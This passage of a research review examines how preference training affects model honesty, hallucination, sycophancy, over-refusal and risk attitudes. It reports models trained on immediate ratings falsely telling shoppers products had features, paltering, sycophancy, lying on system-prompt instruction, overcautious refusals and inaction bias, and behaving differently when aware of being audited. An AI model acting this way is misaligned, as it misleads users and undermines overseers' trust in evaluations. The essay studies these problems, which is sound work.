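| Developer | Earlier model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022): 26.3% | GPT-4.5: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024): 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 2.1% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023): 6% | Grok 3: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024): 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 1.8% |

The team also tested models on 1,500 medical images and reported that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second number looks like an error, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, and the rates listed for the four 2025 models average about 10%.

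The study counted only explicit statements about the model's own limits as disclaimers, not advice to see a doctor. It therefore shows that models stopped writing statements like "I am not qualified to give medical advice", but those models may still have recommended the lower-risk option.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the disclaimers disappeared because models answering medical questions may favor fluent conversation and user engagement. This would fit the evidence that raters dislike caveats, but they didn't test it. Models may also have needed the warnings less. Among the models that read images, those with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides accuracy, so the rise in accuracy may not have caused the fall in disclaimers. Developers may also have put warnings on the screen around the answer,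 where a test through the API would miss them.

GPT-4o changed fastest. Its disclaimer rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November. Such quick changes between versions probably came from later stages of training rather than pretraining, but they could reflect new example answers or a deliberate change of policy as easily as raters' preferences.

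Some of the lost warnings were useful, because models gave disclaimers significantly more often for images with signs of serious disease than for normal ones. GPT-4 Turbo included a disclaimer for 34% of all mammograms and 52% of the most suspicious ones.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model that doesn't know an answer can admit it or guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that measures this tendency separately from knowledge. It began with 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, which models answer from memory. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

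wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, published these rates in October and November 2026:

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

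Astra's rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That means only about 12% of its answers were wrong. But those wrong answers make up roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right, so it guesses often when it doesn't know the answer.

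A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that always replied "I don't know" would score zero. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The amount of reasoning may matter too. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort, but it is 4% at medium effort in the firm's current ranking. Longer reasoning may lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. The firm also removed easy questions from the test in October, which could explain some of the gap.

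Developers' positions have changed a good deal within a year. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to less guessing, and the strong results of OpenAI and xAI to higher accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place shortly afterwards because of its accuracy, although its hallucination rate was still high. The large models that guess least are now Google's, while the most accurate one is from Anthropic.

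Hallucination figures from different tests are not comparable. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model in the table, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found that the company changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. Both figures are far below 59%, probably mainly because OpenAI measured something else.

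Some models abstain too much. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, invented an answer 73.3% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 7.3% of the time. But models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate of invented answers on such a test partly reflects a general reluctance to answer.

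### An explanation without raters

People's preference for confident answers is one possible cause of guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose another in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining makes some errors inevitable, because a model can't always tell true statements from similar-looking false ones. In their account, models then keep guessing because developers optimise them for tests, most of which reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

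Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess then earns 0.2 points on average and an honest admission earns none, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and abstaining is better. In general, if a wrong answer costs k points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

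k / (1 + k).

That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of one point, so even a model trained to maximise it should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%. Some of those answers would be wrong, which would raise its hallucination rate.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks score answers. They doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help while the tests that dominate the rankings still reward guessing.

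Their explanation applies even if nobody prefers confident answers. If a program that checks answers to mathematics problems gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, training on its scores will teach a model to guess. This matters more as such training becomes more common.

The two explanations are compatible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that benchmarks, public rankings and reward models all penalise abstention. One of its examples is WildBench, which grades answers to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. WildBench can give partial credit for uncertainty, but its guidelines suggest a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor fabrications. The experiments with reward models also support the claim, since many of these models score hedged answers below confident ones even when the confident ones are wrong.

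A developer could separate the two causes by training copies of one model with and without human preferences, and with and without a penalty for wrong answers on checkable tasks. Kalai and colleagues' explanation would look stronger if the penalty removed most of the guessing, but raters would be the more likely cause if guessing stayed common until the developer also removed the human preferences.

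### Agreeing with users

In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested sided with users far more often than human advisers did. After OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update that year, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford built a benchmark named ELEPHANT. VentureBeat reported that every model the researchers tested was sycophantic to some degree. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that sycophancy varied widely among 18 models, while their reasoning abilities were becoming more alike.

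Anthropic has since reported steady improvement in its own models. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, summarised in Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), it rated the model less sycophantic than earlier Claude models and other leading models. In June, it described sycophancy in Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a model can overcorrect.

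The September results come from an automated audit in which one model plays users and sets up situations from about 2,100 written scenarios, and another grades the tested model's behaviour. The audit defines sycophancy as unprompted "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 without some of its safeguards, was less sycophantic than earlier models. Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the best audit results of any model so far. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, adds that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure.

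Less flattery doesn't always mean more honesty. Mythos 5.1 had become less deferential to users, but it was also more likely than recent Claude models to lie when a system prompt told it to and the harm seemed low. Training that targets flattery of users may not affect this increased deference to the businesses that write system prompts.

The audit is also limited because models often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of its models' internal activity. Awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice the model made in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness improves or worsens behaviour, or by how much. If models flatter less when they think they are being tested, the audit overstates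 the improvement.

The models also have no information about the simulated users, as they do about many real ones. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine leading models information about the user, such as personality traits or earlier conversations. The models then generally offered more emotional validation and were more deferential. Whether they also adopted the user's beliefs more readily depended on their role. A hedge can be a way to avoid contradicting someone, and Kelley and Riedl group hedging with deference.

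The evidence for a decline in sycophancy since 2025 is therefore reasonably consistent but narrow. Most of it comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and it covers flattery and agreement in conversation, not whether the models' recommendations have become safer.

### What the differences between developers show

None of these measurements isolates the effect of preference training, because released models also differ in the example answers they learned to imitate, their developers' written principles and the amount of training on checkable tasks. Even a single model behaves differently with another system prompt, as Fable 5.1 did, and perhaps with more time to reason. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-6.2 Astra guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%.

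The size of the gap still suggests that people's dislike of "I don't know" isn't the only thing determining how often models guess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for many of the same users, and that dislike presumably doesn't depend on whose model they are using, so on its own it should produce similar guessing rates. Google's recent models show that a developer can sell a leading model that usually admits ignorance. The Claude results show that a developer can nearly eliminate over-refusal while also reducing flattery.

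The gap doesn't rule out the possibility that preference training makes every model guess somewhat more than it otherwise would. If each company then corrected for this to a different degree, the released models' rates could still range from 4% to 59%.

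## The choices models recommend: bold, safe or agreeable

Tests of flattery, refusals and guessing measure how a model talks to people. A model could improve on all of them and still advise everyone to open the café, so researchers also need to look at which option it recommends. Its advice could be biased towards the riskier option, towards leaving things as they are, or towards whatever the user already favours. In the café example, these biases would lead to different advice.

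| Bias | User is keen to open the café | User would rather keep the job | User is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the riskier option | Open it | Open it | Open it |
| Towards inaction | Keep the job | Keep the job | Keep the job |
| Towards the user's leaning | Open it | Keep the job | No consistent advice |

A test that uses only keen users can't distinguish a bold model from an agreeable one, because both would tell these users to go ahead. The test also needs reluctant users, whom only the bold model would encourage to go ahead.

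Risk aversion would produce the same advice as a bias towards inaction, because keeping the job is both the safer option and the one that changes nothing. A scenario in which staying is riskier would distinguish the two. For example, if the person's employer were close to bankruptcy and a stable company had offered them a job, a model biased towards inaction would tell them to stay, while a risk-averse model would tell them to move.

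Much of the earlier evidence fits more than one of these biases. When OpenAI reported that its GPT-4o update had urged "impulsive actions", it didn't say whether the users were already inclined to take them. Community Alignment's annotators preferred conventional recommendations, which could reflect a dislike of risk or a dislike of change.

### A shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings

The most direct evidence that preference training can change recommendations comes from a simulated shop. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two small Llama models to advise customers who want a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant sees a table listing the price and eight features of three products. The customer has to ask about the features, then buys one product or none.

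The researchers scored the outcome separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. If the product has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers. Right after the customer made a decision, it chose which of two conversations it preferred, and the researchers trained the assistant on 10,000 of these comparisons. Satisfaction rose steadily during training, but the outcome score fell below zero, which means customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The researchers saw the same pattern in assistants trained to recommend restaurants and online courses.

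This happens because a customer who rates the assistant before the product arrives can only rate what they expect, and the assistant's answer shapes that expectation. If none of the televisions has 8K resolution and the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing and scores 0. If the assistant instead claims that the cheapest one has 8K, the customer expects a score of 1 but gets −1. The false claim therefore scores one point higher than the admission when the customer rates the conversation immediately, but one point lower when they rate it after seeing the television.

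Liang and colleagues trained another version of the assistant on feedback that the simulated customer gave after learning the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could harm people, so the researchers used a model to simulate them, a method they call *hindsight simulation*. The simulator has no access to the conversation, so the assistant can earn a better rating only by leading the customer to a better choice, not by making the simulator more optimistic. With this feedback, satisfaction and outcome scores rose together.

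The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. Each participant had to find a product that met a set requirement and then rate the assistant. They rated it again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
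|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants before they learned the outcome. The difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance with about 100 people in each group. A company that recorded only these ratings in an A/B test would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served people better.

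These results show what training can do when customers can't check a claim before they rate it, but not how often real customers would reward a false one, because a model supplied all the training feedback. The human participants were also shopping to meet someone else's requirements, with nothing of their own at stake.

Feedback given in hindsight doesn't reward caution as such. Suppose the table doesn't give a television's resolution, but there is a 70% chance that it is 8K. If this is the cheapest suitable set, persuading the customer to buy it gives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 0 if an honest "I don't know" puts them off. An assistant trained on outcomes could learn to make good bets on people's behalf without telling them about the risk.

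The café is also much harder to simulate than a television purchase, because its success depends on rents, customers and winters over many years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. Errors in the simulator can bias the assistant's advice even though, as they correctly argue, such errors give it no incentive to mislead anyone. If the simulator predicted that nearly every café would fail, training would reward warnings about sound business plans as well as weak ones.

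### Claims the assistant couldn't support

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, looked more closely at what the assistants trained on immediate ratings had learned. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. The team built 3,600 shopping scenarios and controlled the information the assistant had about the cheapest product. The product had the feature the customer wanted in a third of the scenarios and lacked it in another third. In the rest, the assistant had no information about the feature. A separate model classified the assistant's claims.

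The results are for Llama 3 8B, before and after training.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature | Said it was uncertain | Said the product lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

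When the assistant has no information, the honest response is to abstain, but training cut abstentions in these cases from 62% to under 10%. The assistant also became much less likely to tell customers that the product they were considering lacked a feature they wanted. It was right more often about products that did have the feature, but probably only because it now said yes most of the time.

The training seems to have changed the model's claims more than its beliefs. To estimate its beliefs, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated a *Bullshit Index*:

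index = 1 − |correlation between beliefs and claims|.

A model whose claims always match its beliefs scores 0, and a model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores 1. A consistent liar would also score 0, because its claims still depend on what it believes. After training, the model much more often asserted that products had a feature, even when it gave this a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

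They also found more *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. An assistant might praise an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk, which could lead somebody to make an investment they would otherwise have avoided. People often disagreed about whether an answer contained paltering or other kinds of bullshit, so these results are less reliable than the counts of false claims.

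Neither shopping study can show which bias the assistants acquired. Telling a customer that the cheap television has 8K resolution encourages them to act, to risk their money and to believe what they had hoped was true, so a bias toward any of these could produce the same answer. A study could separate them by including customers who hoped to be talked out of a purchase. If the trained assistant told those customers that the television was unsuitable, it would have learned to agree with people and not simply to sell.

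### Risk aversion after training on ethical examples

A group of economists reports a change in the other direction. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, conclude that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk-averse. (Shumiao Ouyang is not the Ouyang who led the InstructGPT paper.)

They gave 50 models five tasks and repeated each one 100 times. Two of the tasks asked the model to describe its own attitude to risk. The others involved imaginary money:

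- Bet any part of $10 on a gamble with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it.
- Choose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payoff of 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70.
- Divide a sum between a share index fund and Treasury bonds, given the past returns and volatility of each.

Many models leaned towards caution, but some bet everything. Models that an outside ranking rated as safer tended to be more risk-averse. This link was weak, accounting for about 9% of the variation between models in the questionnaire and 8% in the index fund task.

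To test whether training could cause the caution, the researchers fine-tuned five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Mistral, a small open model, changed the most.

| Task | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount bet out of $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Gamble chosen (1 is safest, 6 is riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
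| Allocation to the index fund (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, a 10% increase in the score on ethical questions went with a fall of 2% to 8% in risk-taking.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, not preference-based fine-tuning, although each example in the dataset pairs a good answer with a bad one. Their "base" Mistral had already been trained to follow instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a small set of ethical examples can make a chat model choose safer gambles, but it provides no direct evidence about the effect of raters' preferences.

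It is also unclear how much of the change was caution. Ouyang and colleagues argue that the risk aversion persists even when they instruct a model to love risk. With that instruction, the fully tuned Mistral bet nothing out of $10, while the original bet $8.16. But a version tuned only on the harmlessness examples bet $9.00, more than the original. In the index fund task, the fully tuned model's allocation was 3.92 when told to love risk, 3.43 when told to be neutral and 3.61 when told to avoid risk. These answers are so similar that the model may have just become worse at following the instruction. Its score on a sentiment test also fell from 70% to 17%, although its general reasoning scores changed little. Tuning a copy of Mistral on 178 neutral examples would help show how much of the change came from the ethical content of the tuning examples.

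An earlier version of the study supports the finding for the combined tuning but not every finding for its separate parts. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) used a different copy of Mistral and a gamble with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. After tuning on all the examples, the average bet fell from $6.98 to $1.82. Betting less on that gamble costs nothing on average. In the later study, if "winning" means a profit of two and a half times the stake, each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so betting less reduces the average gain. The versions of Mistral tuned only on harmlessness or only on helpfulness mostly described themselves as risk-neutral in the earlier study and always as risk-averse in the later one.

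In the 2024 paper, the models also read companies' earnings calls and judged whether each company planned to increase or cut investment, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.124 for the original model and 0.001 for the fully tuned one. The researchers interpret this as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment. But "no information" and "no change" both scored 0, so the tuned model may have abstained more often rather than expected companies to invest less.

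Most importantly for the café, the gambling tasks test how much the model itself would invest, and a model that won't bet an imaginary $10 might still encourage an excited user to bet their savings.

### Risk aversion across newer models

Models other than those Ouyang and colleagues tuned are also cautious in these tasks. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. Each model had to reply with a single letter. The researchers read the internal scores for each letter in open models and estimated commercial models' preferences from repeated choices. Every model was risk-averse, but the degree varied between developers, so customers of different companies could end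 up with quite different portfolios.

The models rejected portfolios that were worse on both return and risk, and they rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. However, reordering the options or adding a third that nobody should choose could change how strongly a model preferred one of them. The ranking usually stayed the same, and changed only when the choice was close.

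As in training, a shift in scores has the most effect when a model is evenly split. If listing two options in a new order adds 0.5 to the gap between their scores, a 50% chance of choosing the favoured option rises to 62%, but a 98% chance rises only to 99%. Wording would therefore matter most for difficult decisions, which people are likely to want advice about.

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to have particular levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched the targets closely. They note that this differs from training on human comparisons. Still, it shows that a developer can deliberately set a model's risk tolerance, and that the caution they measured isn't inevitable in language models.

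### Inaction and the word "no"

Psychologists have tested the preference for doing nothing separately from aversion to risk, which it can resemble. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with people in a series of studies. In the first, 285 Americans and four models responded to 22 dilemmas. Some set a moral rule against a greater benefit, and others set self-interest against the common good.

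In the moral dilemmas, the models usually favoured inaction, and more strongly than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job you hate but that helps many people. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

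The models were also biased towards the word "no". In a study with 491 people, the average gap between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

A bias towards answering "no" is different from a preference for inaction. If the person with the café asks "Should I open it?" and then "Should I keep my job instead?", a model that prefers inaction answers "no" and then "yes". A model biased towards "no" rejects both options, so its advice depends on which question the person asks.

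Answering "no" isn't always cautious, either. The researchers adapted that study's dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. If somebody asks "Was I wrong to miss my sister's party?", answering "no" takes their side. A tendency to answer "no" could therefore look like caution when a user asks for advice and like sycophancy when a user asks to be judged.

The last study bears most directly on training. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". Neither the pretrained version nor Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had these biases. The Centaur result suggests that the biases come from something about training a chatbot, not from fine-tuning in general. But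 the chat version had learned from example answers as well as from preferences, so comparing it with the pretrained version can't show which stage caused the biases.

Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of answers are "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases". One reason is that a rater usually compares two answers to the same prompt. One rater may think "no" is a sensible reply to "Should I open the café?", and another may think it is a sensible reply to the opposite question. Neither can see that the model contradicted itself, so their choices can't train a reward model to penalise it.

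The results of such studies are sensitive to the format of the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements could change when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that this undermines earlier conclusions about models' moral views. Cheung and colleagues tested logically equivalent versions of their dilemmas, so their results carry more weight than results from a single wording would. A preference that appears when a model must choose between two options may still disappear in a long reply that discusses both.

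### Matching advice to the user

A model can also infer an attitude to risk that the user never expressed. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models descriptions of 400 fictional people, half of them women. Llama 3 8B classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the men. When it played these people and had $10 to invest, it put an average of $5.11 into shares as the women and $6.33 as the men. A model that made the same assumptions when giving advice might encourage a man to open the café but warn a woman with the same business plan against it.

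The researchers then used DPO to make a model's statements match each person's supposed attitude to risk. For a risk-seeking person, the chosen statement might describe the thrill of a risky bet and the rejected one favour lower-risk options. For a risk-averse person, the chosen statement was cautious. The same algorithm could teach the model to make bold statements for one user and cautious ones for another, depending on which statement was marked as better.

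The labels were a model's own guesses about the fictional people, so this training could reinforce a stereotype. Adapting financial advice to how much risk a client can accept makes sense, but an adviser would need to ask the client.

### An experiment that could separate the biases

The shopping studies used preference training but did not vary what customers hoped to hear. Ouyang and colleagues measured attitudes to risk but trained on example answers. Cheung and colleagues compared a pretrained model with a finished chatbot, but not with the stages in between. A single experiment could combine the strengths of all three.

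Researchers would write a set of dilemmas, such as whether to leave a job to open a café. Each dilemma would have three versions with the same facts, in which the user sounds keen, reluctant or undecided. Only the tone should convey keenness, because a new fact, such as years of experience running a kitchen, would be a good reason to change the advice. Researchers would also phrase the question two ways in each version, so that "yes" sometimes meant opening the café and sometimes meant keeping the job. With 200 dilemmas, this makes 1,200 prompts.

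Doing nothing would be the safer option in half of the dilemmas and the riskier one in the other half. Medical questions are useful for the second half. Somebody with chest pain, for example, is safer going to hospital than waiting at home. Doctors could also agree beforehand how urgent each case was, which nobody can do for the café. The researchers would need to count excessive and insufficient urgency separately, because otherwise a model that sent ten people to hospital needlessly and told ten others to wait when they needed treatment would look well balanced on average.

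Researchers would give the same prompts to copies of an open model, such as OLMo 3, saved after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. A pretrained model may not answer questions reliably, but researchers could compare the probabilities it gives to the two options, much as Buchanan and Foster did. They would also need full replies from the later copies, because a forced choice doesn't show whether a model would hedge or abstain.

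A simple formula could then estimate all three biases together:

log-odds of recommending an option = r × R + s × S + u × U.

R is 1 if the option is the riskier one and −1 if it is the safer one. S is 1 if the option leaves things as they are and −1 if it requires a change. U is 1 if the user favours the option, −1 if they favour the other one and 0 if they are undecided. The researchers would estimate r, s and u for each copy of the model. A change in one of these estimates between copies would show how that stage of training had affected that bias.

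Suppose a model is biased slightly against risk (r = −0.5), slightly towards inaction (s = 0.3) and towards agreeing with users (u = 1). Preference training then raises u to 2 and leaves r and s unchanged. The table shows how often the model would recommend opening the café, given these invented numbers.

| Copy of the model | Keen user | Undecided user | Reluctant user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
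| Before preference training | 55% | 31% | 14% | 33% |
| After preference training | 77% | 31% | 6% | 38% |

The model has learned to follow people's leanings more closely. It is bolder with users who already lean towards the risk, no bolder than before with undecided users, and more cautious with reluctant ones. A study that reported only the average would show slightly bolder advice. A developer who responded to that result by adding a general penalty for risky advice would make things worse for reluctant users, who may be turning down a good opportunity.

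Researchers could also train further copies, one each on annotators' judgements, users' immediate ratings and users' ratings after a simulated outcome. If u rose mainly in the copy trained on immediate ratings, developers could reduce the bias by changing when they ask for feedback. If u had already risen after supervised fine-tuning, they would also need to look at the example answers.
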